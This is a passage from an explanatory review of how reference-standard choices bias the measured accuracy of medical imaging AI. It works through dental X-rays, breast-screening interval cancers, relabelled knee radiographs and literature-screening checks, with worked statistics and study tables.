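If the endodontists' X-ray readings had served as the reference instead of the CT scans, Diagnocat's measured recall would have been 67.9%, because it flagged 57 of the 84 teeth the endodontists flagged. That is 20 percentage points higher than its recall against CT, with the same teeth and the same AI output. The other 24 points of the gap between the studies must come from their other differences or from chance. Chance alone could account for them, since 67.9% lies inside the smaller study's confidence interval.

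Shared misses produce the 20-point gap in recall. If the errors had been independent, Diagnocat and the endodontists would both have missed about 22 of the 121 lesions (42 × 63/121), but they both missed 41. The endodontists' five false alarms lowered Diagnocat's measured recall, because Diagnocat repeated none of them. Without them, its measured recall would have been 57/79, or 72%.

Precision here is nearly the same against both references, at 57/68 (84%) against the endodontists and 58/68 (85%) against CT. The difference is one lesion that Diagnocat found and the endodontists missed.

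Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that Diagnocat agrees so often with clinicians because its developers trained it on X-rays annotated by experts, whose limitations it inherited. They also lowered the estimated probability above which it flags a lesion from 50% to 30%. Diagnocat then found 85 of the 121 lesions, including at least six that the endodontists had missed, but its false alarms rose from 10 to 48 among the 218 healthy teeth. Flagging teeth at random at this false-alarm rate would catch about nine of the 42 lesions the endodontists missed, so the six do not show that Diagnocat can detect lesions that endodontists cannot.

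Even 47.9% may overestimate Diagnocat's recall against tissue. The CT readers used information other than the X-ray, but CT's errors can still be correlated with Diagnocat's because small lesions are harder to see on both kinds of image. If CT shows 89% of the disease and Diagnocat misses everything that CT misses, Diagnocat's recall against tissue is 0.89 × 47.9%, or about 43%.

### How a reported 90% could mean 26%

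Most studies have no CT scans to use as a reference standard, so Alkhattab and Bokhary ask what a reported recall would mean if the model only reproduced a reader's labels.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 teeth, 370 are diseased. A reader flags 100 teeth, all correctly, so the reader's recall is 27%, as in the cadaver study. The model flags 90 of those 100 teeth, so its measured recall is 90%. It also flags 18 of the other 900, or 2%. Those 900 include the 270 diseased teeth that the reader missed. If the model flags these at the same rate, it finds about five of them, and its true recall is (90 + 5)/370, or 26%.

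In general, let r be the model's measured recall, a the share of the reader's negatives that the model flags, and s_H the reader's true recall. Under this scenario, the model's true recall is:

s_A = r × s_H + a × (1 − s_H)

The first term counts the lesions that the reader found and the model found too. The second counts those that the reader missed and the model flagged anyway. The formula assumes that the model responds to the disease only through whatever made the reader flag a tooth. The result depends heavily on the reader's recall, as the following values show for r = 90% and a = 2%:

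| Source of the reader's recall | Reader's recall | Model's true recall in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cadavers, single film X-ray | 16% | 16% |
| Cadavers, single digital X-ray | 27% | 26% |
| Cadavers, digital X-rays from several angles | 38% | 35% |
| Living patients, compared with CT | 55% | 50% |
| Second cadaver study, in the review by Yapp and colleagues | 60% | 55% |

Alkhattab and Bokhary use the first four values. The fifth would more than double their headline figure of 26%, so 26% is better read as a pessimistic example than a typical result.

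The review then adds a parameter, λ, for blind spots that the model shares with the reader, and multiplies the second term of the formula by (1 − λ). When λ is 1, the model finds none of the lesions that the reader missed, and true recall in the example falls from 26% to 24%. The drop is small because the model already misses 98% of those lesions when λ is 0. The review defines λ as the share of all the reader's misses that the model also misses, but in the formula it is the share of the remaining 2% that shared blind spots cause the model to miss.

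Alkhattab and Bokhary stress that their scenario is not known to describe any published model, but the counts for Diagnocat come close to it. Measured against the endodontists' X-ray readings, Diagnocat had a recall of 67.9% and flagged 11 of the 255 teeth (4.3%) that the endodontists had not flagged. The endodontists' own recall, measured against CT scans, was 65.3%. From these numbers, the formula gives Diagnocat a true recall of 45.8%, about two points below the 47.9% measured against the CT scans. An evaluator could not have used the formula to avoid the CT scans, because the endodontists' recall also came from them.

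### Why same-image data cannot settle the question

An evaluator who has only the reader's labels for the 1,000 teeth knows that the reader flagged 100 and that the model flagged 90 of those and 18 others. Many different truths are compatible with these counts, even if every tooth that the reader flagged was diseased:

| Lesions the reader missed | The model's 18 extra flags | Model's true recall |
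|---|---|---|
| 270 | All false alarms | 90/370 = 24% |
| 270 | All real lesions | 108/370 = 29% |
| None | All false alarms | 90/100 = 90% |
| 18 | All real lesions | 108/118 = 92% |

Measured recall is 90% in every row. To tell which row is correct, the evaluator would need to know how many lesions the reader missed and how many of those the model found, and a comparison with the reader's labels doesn't provide either number. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore conclude that evaluators cannot determine the size or direction of the error from such data. This is consistent with the finding by Walter and colleagues that correlated errors can bias recall upward or downward.

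Outside information narrows the range. If the evaluator accepts from the cadaver study that readers find 27% of lesions, only the first two rows remain possible, and true recall is between 24% and 29%. If readers instead found 60%, true recall would be between 54% and 65%. In this example, the evaluator could then say that the measured recall of 90% is far too high, but not by how much.

### Blinding removes incorporation bias but not shared misses

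A reference standard can also be wrong because the test under evaluation helped to produce it, a problem called incorporation bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked or broken shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, which the surgeon made after looking at those same X-rays and scans. A related problem arises when a reader who knows the test result searches harder for disease after a positive one.

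An evaluator can prevent both by not showing the AI's output to the people who make the reference. But blinding doesn't help a reader see a lesion that isn't visible on the X-ray. The endodontists who read the X-rays for Allihaibi and colleagues did not know what Diagnocat had flagged, yet the number of lesions that both they and Diagnocat missed was still almost twice what chance predicts. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no statement in the 44 studies that the model's output had been used in the human labels, so stricter blinding would have made little difference to most of them.

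The remedy is a reference standard based on information the model did not use. Scanning every patient with CT would add radiation and cost, and would limit evaluation to places that have CT, which often aren't the places with the most disease. An evaluator can instead scan a subsample selected by a known rule and correct the estimate statistically. The subsample has to include teeth that both the reader and the model called healthy. In the study by Allihaibi and colleagues, 41 of 244 such teeth (about one in six) had a lesion on CT.

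### Agreement with experts as the thing to measure

A specialist's reading of the same X-ray is the right reference if a clinic only wants software that marks the dark patches a specialist would mark, so that a busy dentist overlooks fewer of them. It may be unfair to mark such software down for lesions that the X-ray does not show. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept this, provided that the study calls its result concordance with expert reading. They object when a paper presents the same number as accuracy in detecting apical periodontitis, because some readers will think it measures detection of the disease itself. According to the review, cost-effectiveness models have already used the higher figures as if they were recall against the disease.

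A dark patch at the root tip can have a cause other than apical periodontitis. In one series of 1,611 root-tip lesions, 5.6% had a cause other than an infected tooth, and in a series of surgical biopsies the share was 42%. A model could therefore agree with specialists about every dark patch and still misclassify a tumour as inflammation.

Concordance also cannot show that a model outperforms the people it is compared with, because any lesion that the model finds and they miss counts as a false positive. Issa and colleagues conclude that algorithms can discover patterns that the human eye cannot, but they would have recorded any such discovery by Diagnocat in their study as an error.

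### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which list what a paper should disclose. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reports that 13 of 16 documents include an item on defining the reference standard or describing the annotation. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined five guidelines that apply to dental AI and found that none includes an item on whether the labels are independent of the test under evaluation.

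Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, advise authors to drop the term "ground truth" because the labels may be uncertain. They ask authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, give the number and qualifications of the annotators, and measure how much the annotators varied. They also ask authors to justify their choice of reference and discuss its potential errors and biases. A careful author could explain in that discussion that the labels came from the same image, but they don't specifically ask for this.

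*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers diagnostic tests more broadly. One item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is about blinding, specifically whether the people who assessed the reference standard had access to the test results. A study that used the endodontists' X-ray readings as its reference could truthfully report that the endodontists had no access, and its measured recall would still be 20 points too high.

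QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the quality of published studies, comes closer. Reviewers using it must judge whether the reference standard is likely to classify the condition correctly, and a reviewer who knew the cadaver results would have to answer no if that standard was a single radiograph. Its successor, QUADAS-3, was released in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using QUADAS-3 begin by defining the ideal accuracy trial for their question. A reviewer interested in apical periodontitis would be unlikely to design a trial whose reference standard was a second reading of the same X-ray, so this step could expose the problem even without a specific question about it.

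Alkhattab and Bokhary propose extending an existing guideline, CLAIM, rather than writing a new one. Authors following it would also state, under the item on the choice of reference, whether the labels are independent of the test.

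## Breast screening: counting the cancers that appear later

A second scan, such as the CT used for teeth, is one source of evidence that a model has not seen. Another is what happens to the patient afterwards. Breast screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms, and in most European programmes two radiologists read each set of images, called mammograms. If they find something suspicious, the programme calls the woman back for tests that may include a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a sample of tissue. (Screening papers use "recall" for calling a woman back. Here it keeps its statistical meaning.)

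Women whose mammograms look normal do not get a biopsy. If the radiologists and an AI system both miss a cancer, the records at first list the woman as healthy and their readings as correct. The error is discovered if a doctor diagnoses the cancer before her next screening, in which case it is called an interval cancer. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, so researchers can check whether the AI flags the earlier mammograms.

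### How follow-up changes the scores

In a hypothetical screening round, 80 women have breast cancer. The radiologists find 60 of the cancers, and biopsies confirm them. An AI system flags 54 of those 60 mammograms, so its measured recall is 54/60, or 90%. Over the next two years, the other 20 cancers appear as interval cancers. The AI had flagged 4 of them, so its recall over all 80 is 58/80, or 72.5%.

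Before the follow-up, the 16 cancers that everyone missed counted as true negatives, and the 4 that only the AI found counted as false alarms. Follow-up therefore lowers measured recall and raises measured precision. Biopsies rarely give false positives, so the bias in recall is c1/s_H, as with the annotator who raised no false alarms. Here c1 is 0.675 − 0.725 × 0.75 = 0.131, and dividing it by s_H = 0.75 gives the 17.5-point bias.

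### A million Norwegian examinations

In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran Vara, a commercial AI system, on examinations done at ten Norwegian breast centres between 2004 and 2021. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 appeared as interval cancers within two years. Vara scores each examination, and the researchers tried several thresholds for flagging those with the highest scores.

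| Share of examinations flagged | Recall, cancers found at screening | Recall, interval cancers | Recall, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 80.1% |
| 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 50.6% |

Including the interval cancers lowers recall by 13 to 15 percentage points at every threshold. Sampling error is only about one point either way because there are so many cancers. The probability that the AI scores a randomly chosen cancer case above a cancer-free one also falls, from 97.4% (95% confidence interval 97.2–97.6%) to 92.1% (91.7–92.4%).

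At the 3% threshold, the AI missed 1,468 of the 1,812 interval cancers. If its errors had been independent of the radiologists', it would have missed about 600. Counting the interval cancers hardly changes precision. The AI flagged about 30,500 examinations, of which 16% had a screen-detected cancer and 17% had either a screen-detected or an interval cancer.

Leaving out interval cancers can also make a software update look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so the share without that score fell by half. Among interval cancers, the share given the highest score went from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update made the system agree more with the radiologists without helping it find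 the cancers they miss.

### Comparing the AI with a radiologist

The choice of which cancers to count can decide whether an AI system or a radiologist looks better. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested the commercial system Lunit on 249,402 Danish screenings and compared it with the first of the two radiologists who had read each one.

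| Cancers counted | AI's recall | First radiologist's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| Also interval cancers | 63.6% (61.4–65.6%) | 63.5% (61.4–65.6%) |
| Also cancers found at the next screening or two to seven years later | 35.9% (34.5–37.4%) | 31.5% (30.1–32.8%) |

The second row shows a tie only because the researchers chose the AI's threshold to produce one. The first row favours the radiologist, whose reading helped decide which women got a biopsy. This is the incorporation bias described for dental X-rays. When the AI alone flagged a woman, nobody called her back, so any cancer she had would be counted only if a doctor diagnosed it later. Kühl and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the comparison towards the radiologists.

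### Which later cancers should count

Not every interval cancer was missed at screening, because some grow so fast that they were too small to see at the time or weren't there at all. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had later appeared. They judged that 8 (17%) had been obvious at screening, 19 (41%) had shown nothing that warranted calling the woman back, and the rest had shown faint or non-specific signs. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) classified 82 of 119 interval cancers (69%) in a Swiss programme as having no visible abnormality even in hindsight.

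If 41% of the Norwegian interval cancers were invisible at screening, and the AI flagged none of those, its recall at the 3% threshold would be 74% over the remaining cancers. If 69% were invisible, recall would be 80%, almost as high as the 81.5% measured without follow-up. So the size of the correction depends heavily on how many interval cancers are judged to have been visible at screening.

Radiologists judge whether a cancer was visible at screening by looking at the same mammograms, so their blind spots can re-enter the reference standard. An AI system may detect something they cannot see even in hindsight. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Moshina and colleagues report on 120 interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest score. The system had marked the right place in 93 of them, but in 37 of these 93, reviewers saw no reason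 to call the woman back. Excluding "invisible" cancers would leave these detections out of the AI's measured recall. In practice, though, a radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot may well dismiss the mark.

Follow-up also misses some cancers that were present at the time of the mammogram. A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening, where it is found and counted as a detection for that round, and some would never cause symptoms. Interval cancers therefore overrepresent fast-growing disease. Among the Norwegian invasive cancers with a recorded grade, 37% of the interval cancers had the most aggressive grade, compared with 20% of those found at screening. Longer follow-up includes more of the slow cancers but also more that did not exist at the time of the mammogram, and no length of follow-up separates the two. Including both kinds is probably why both recall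 figures in the last row of the Danish table are so low.

Hovda and colleagues also could not check whether the AI had reacted to the cancer or to something harmless elsewhere, because they had only one score for each examination. Flagging 3% of examinations at random would have caught about 54 of the interval cancers, compared with the 344 that the AI flagged. If 78% of those 344 flags were in the right place, as in the study of 120 cancers, overall recall would fall only from 67% to 66%.

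The effect is much larger on claims that AI finds cancers radiologists miss. In the review by Moshina and colleagues, the AI gave an intermediate or high score to 27 of the 46 interval cancers (59%) but marked the right place in only 16 (35%). *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, among women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the tool gave an intermediate or elevated score to 10 of 18 interval cancers but marked the actual cancer in 3.

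### Randomising women instead of labelling images

A randomised trial can compare two ways of screening without determining which cancers were visible or correctly labelling every mammogram. Researchers randomly assign each woman to one of the two and count the confirmed cancers in each group. Large groups should start with about the same number of cancers, including those that nobody will find.

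The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks, and they made the final decision.

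*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
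| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% CI) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Recall (95% CI) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target. Lund University announced fewer missed cancers and 12% fewer interval cancers. The 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the confidence interval also allows for an 18% increase.

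With the AI, screening found 29% more cancers per woman (ratio 1.29, 95% CI 1.09–1.51) and raised almost the same number of false alarms, even though most examinations no longer had a second radiologist. If the AI had only repeated the radiologists' judgements, and so shared their errors, removing the second radiologist should have caused more cancers to be missed.

This ratio may be a better guide to how the pathways differ than the two recall figures. If each group had N cancers at screening, the true recall of the two pathways is 338/N and 262/N, and their ratio is 1.29 whatever N is. The ratio of the reported recall figures is only 1.09 because researchers divided the cancers found in each group by that group's known total, which was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance would produce a gap that large between the totals only about 2% of the time. A likely explanation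 is that some of the control group's cancers are still undiagnosed. If that group also had 420, the recall of standard reading would be 62% rather than the reported 73.8%.

Some of those undiagnosed cancers may never cause harm, and finding those would lead to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, with 3 in each group. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, so its effect on them is unknown.

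In a paired trial, the AI and the radiologists read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI gave a detection ratio of 1.04 (95% CI 1.00–1.09). The unknown number of missed cancers also cancels out of this ratio. But a cancer found by either reader gets treated, so the trial cannot show how many interval cancers there would have been if each pathway had been used alone.

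MASAI tested radiologists working with the AI, so it does not give the AI's own recall or precision either. The radiologists often overruled the AI, calling back only 39% of the women it placed in its highest-risk group. A mark in the wrong place counted as a detection only if further tests confirmed a cancer.

A trial also takes years. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Those results apply to version 1.7 of Transpara, while Moshina and colleagues were already using version 2.1. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. England has since begun a trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest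 AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the last women screened are followed for two years, its full interval-cancer results could not arrive before late 2031.

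## Knee radiographs relabelled by an independent panel

When researchers have neither a second scan nor a later diagnosis, they can ask new experts to relabel the images. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 50 knee X-rays that 51 high-school students had labelled with and without help from an AI classifier. The students were clearly more accurate with the AI when scored against the original reference labels. Their improvement was smaller when measured against the new experts' labels, and could have been due to chance.

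The classifier was trained on other X-rays from the same public collection, so it may have learned to make the same mistakes that appear in the original test labels. Those mistakes would then count as correct when its output was scored against these labels.

### How a model learns its annotators' errors

Training adjusts a model until its output matches the labels. If annotators regularly label images with faint signs of disease as healthy, the model that best matches their labels will do so too. Random errors do less harm because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) cites an experiment by Rolnick and colleagues in which a neural network performed well even after training on very inaccurate labels.

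*The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a model's score rises when the same person labels its training and test data. Two raters each outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on 21 brain scans. The researchers trained the same network once on each rater's outlines and scored it with the Dice score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision over the points in the image.

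| Network trained on | Scored against rater 1 | Scored against rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's outlines | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2's outlines | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Each network scored 0.08 to 0.10 higher against the rater it had learned from than against the other rater. Nobody knows which rater was closer to the truth, so this gap doesn't measure inflation. But the Dice score between the two raters' outlines was only 0.73. With rater 1 as the reference, the network trained on rater 1 would look better than the second human expert.

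The networks also exaggerated the difference between the raters. Rater 1 marked less diseased tissue than rater 2 in 15 of the 21 brains, and rater 1's network marked less than rater 2's in 20. This is probably because each network learned its rater's stable tendency and averaged out the momentary noise. Chew and colleagues separate annotator error into these two parts. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) describes a model that learns each annotator's bias and produces outlines closely resembling that annotator's.

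Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, put the same artificial errors into both the training and the validation labels. Their models still appeared to perform well when 25% of the labels were wrong. A model that reproduced all of those labels would score 100% against them but be right only 75% of the time. The paper gives few figures beyond its accuracy curves, and Klawa works for a data-labelling company that has an interest in the conclusion.

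*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found annotator bias in two of three language datasets and recommends having different people label the training and test sets. This removes personal habits from the comparison, but not errors that any annotator would make on a difficult image. A model also does not always score best against the annotator who labelled its training data. In *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020), models trained on one radiologist's tumour outlines scored better against another's.

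### Fifty X-rays and two sets of labels

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale from 0 to 4. *Incidence and related risk factors of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* describes grade 0 as no signs, grade 1 as possible bony spurs only, and grade 2 as definite spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space. Grades 3 and 4 are more severe. Osteoarthritis conventionally starts at grade 2.

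The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which took yearly images of its participants' knees. Baltay and colleagues chose 25 with an original grade of 0 and 25 with a grade of 2 or higher. Each student labelled all 50 as positive or negative in two sessions 28 days apart, one with the AI and one without, in random order. In the AI session, students answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

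A radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images on the full scale, without seeing the original labels, the AI's output, the students' answers or each other's grades. The set included ten extra images, chosen to add more grade 1 cases, to discourage the graders from thinking only in terms of positive and negative. When the three disagreed on whether an image was positive or negative, they met to agree on a grade.

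Blinding matters most for borderline images. The 17 radiologists who checked labels for *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) could see the labels, which a language model had extracted from radiology reports. They were instructed to choose "Agree Mostly" if a label was plausible. A radiologist following that rule might accept either grade 0 or grade 2 for the same borderline knee, depending on which label was shown.

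In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists could also see the labels they were judging. They disagreed with each other in 47 cases. In 40 of these, one accepted the label while the other saw no disease or could not make out the finding. The paper attributes this to poor image quality, but the displayed label may have influenced the radiologist who accepted it.

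Blinding also helps prevent bias in comparisons between groups of images. The reviewers in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did not know which photographs an algorithm had flagged as probably mislabelled. If they had known, they might have looked harder for errors in the flagged ones. They found label errors in 386 of 934 flagged photographs (41%) and 160 of 1,000 unflagged ones (16%).

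The knee panel changed more than half of the labels:

| Original label | Panel: grade 0 | Panel: grade 1 | Panel: grade 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Positive (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

Baltay and colleagues treat grade 1 as indeterminate, so 23 of the 50 images count as neither positive nor negative. The panel relabelled five of the original negatives as positive and none of the original positives as negative.

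This suggests that the original readers missed disease more often than they overcalled it, but the evidence is weak. A split of five to zero has a p-value of 0.063. The negatives could also change more easily, because they were all close to the boundary, while ten of the original positives were grade 3 or 4 and far from it. The result also depends on excluding grade 1. If grade 1 counts as negative, as it usually does, nine original positives became negative and only five negatives became positive.

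### The benefit of AI help under each standard

| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% CI) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08–1.40) | 0.002 |
| Panel, grade 1 excluded | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 0.178 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. The second row does not rule out a benefit from the AI, because its confidence interval includes the first row's estimate, and two other tests of the same 27 images showed a small gain (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046).

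The two rows differ mainly because they cover different images. On the 27 images alone, the original labels give an odds ratio of 1.14, which is also not significant (p = 0.087).

After seeing the AI's output, students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, judged by the original labels, for a net gain of 125 correct answers. The 23 indeterminate images accounted for 90 of those 125, with 116 answers corrected and 26 made wrong. Accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on the indeterminate images, compared with 2.5 points on the others.

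So the AI seemed most helpful on the images that the panel could not place in either class. It matched the original label on 15 of these 23, and students who followed it tended to move towards that label. This made them more accurate only if the original label was right. The benefit disappeared when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted grade 1 as negative (odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.84). Counting grade 1 as positive instead gave an odds ratio of 1.11 (p = 0.27).

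### Did the original labels inflate the model's own score?

The paper's counts are enough to reconstruct the model's output against the panel's grades:

| | Panel: negative | Panel: indeterminate | Panel: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Model negative | 6 | 14 | 6 |

From these counts and the original labels, the same output can receive five different sets of scores:

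| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 70.0% | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| Original labels, grade 1 excluded | 27 | 74.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Panel, grade 1 excluded | 27 | 77.8% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as negative | 50 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 62.5% |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as positive | 50 | 60.0% | 54.5% | 100% |

In the researchers' main analysis, the model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 77.8%, whereas it should have fallen if the original labels had been inflating it. But 21 of the 27 remaining images were positive, so answering "osteoarthritis" for every image would also have scored 77.8%.

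About half of the rise came from dropping the indeterminate images, and the rest came from the five images relabelled from negative to positive. The model had flagged three of those five, so it gained three correct answers and lost two.

If the panel is right, those two images are the only ones of the 27 that both the original labels and the model missed. The original labels missed five of the 21 positives and the model missed six, so we would expect 1.4 shared misses by chance. Two is only about half an image more than that, which is no evidence of correlated errors. Under the original labels, 51 student answers that agreed with the model on those two images counted as correct, but 101 that agreed with it on the other three positives the labels missed counted as wrong.

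The study could not show whether the model inherited errors in general. The researchers wanted an assistant that was believable but often wrong, so they selected images on which the model had exactly eight misses and seven false alarms by the original labels. That selection fixed the 70.0% before the students or the panel saw any images, and the figure isn't an estimate of how the model would perform on a random sample.

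### How reliable was the panel?

The panel measured its agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is how often pairs of raters agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. Before the consensus meeting, the panel's kappa for positive versus negative was 0.381. If half of its calls were positive, P_e would be 0.5 and P_o would be 0.69. All three readers would then agree on about 54% of the images, compared with 25% by chance. On the full five-grade scale, kappa was 0.181. It was 0.517 on the 27 images in the main analysis, but those exclude the images the panel found hardest.

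The original labels may have been at least as reliable as the panel's. According to *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis*, two experienced readers graded the Initiative's X-rays with a kappa of 0.7, and an expert panel settled their disagreements. The readers also viewed each knee's images from five visits together, which could make a faint spur easier to judge. The kappas come from different sets of images, so they don't prove that the original readers were better.

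The new panel may tend to grade higher. Its average grade was 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the original labels, and this difference could turn some negatives into positives without either group having missed anything. The choice of images also exaggerates the disagreement. None had an original grade of 1, so every image the panel graded 1 counted as a change. Discussion also added inconsistency, because some images with identical sets of individual grades received different final grades.

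The students had no medical training, so the result may not apply to clinicians. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* describes a multicentre study in which AI help significantly improved grading by radiologists and orthopaedists. Three specialist radiologists set the study's reference grades by majority vote, according to EMJ's *AI Improves Radiographer Evaluations of Knee Osteoarthritis*.

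### What dropping hard cases does to a score

Suppose a share h of the cases is hard, and a model's accuracy is A_easy on the easy cases and A_hard on the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is (1 − h)A_easy + hA_hard, so dropping the hard cases raises it by h(A_easy − A_hard). For the knee model scored against the original labels, the increase is 0.46 × (74.1 − 65.2), or 4.1 percentage points.

Human experts also score higher where the reference labellers agree more. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists and took the majority label as the reference. Three other radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two. The reason is that if each expert has a 60% chance of choosing the majority label, a new expert's expected accuracy is also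 60%.

Dropping hard cases can change prevalence too. Google's Gemini 3 was 75% accurate at detecting an enlarged heart across all 500 X-rays and 91% accurate on the 162 with unanimous labels. But only six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 96%. Gemini's F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, fell from 0.66 on the full set to 0.35 on the unanimous cases. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would think the model did much better on the clear cases.

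Averaging the hard cases with the rest can hide a real difference between a model and an expert. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 on the unanimous cases, compared with 0.76 for both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. On cases with a three-to-two split, the models scored slightly higher than the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

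Medical studies often exclude indeterminate cases. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a review of a test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, excludes patients whose reference diagnosis was indeterminate from its recall figures. The figures therefore cover only patients whom experts could classify, though a doctor may most want the test for patients whom experts could not. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* requires authors to explain how they handled indeterminate cases. Pavlou and colleagues recommend giving indeterminate results their own row or column, as in the table of the knee model's output, so that readers can see how each choice changes the score.

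Annotators can also mark every label they consider reasonable, instead of choosing one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared how well five commercial language models rated whether text was toxic. The model that scored best against single forced labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

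## Screening abstracts for literature reviews: what happens when only disagreements are rechecked

A literature search may return thousands of abstracts, and few teams have time to label them all again, so they often recheck only the abstracts on which the AI and the human reviewers disagreed. This corrects the human errors that lowered the AI's score but leaves those that raised it, because on those abstracts the AI made the same error as the reviewers.

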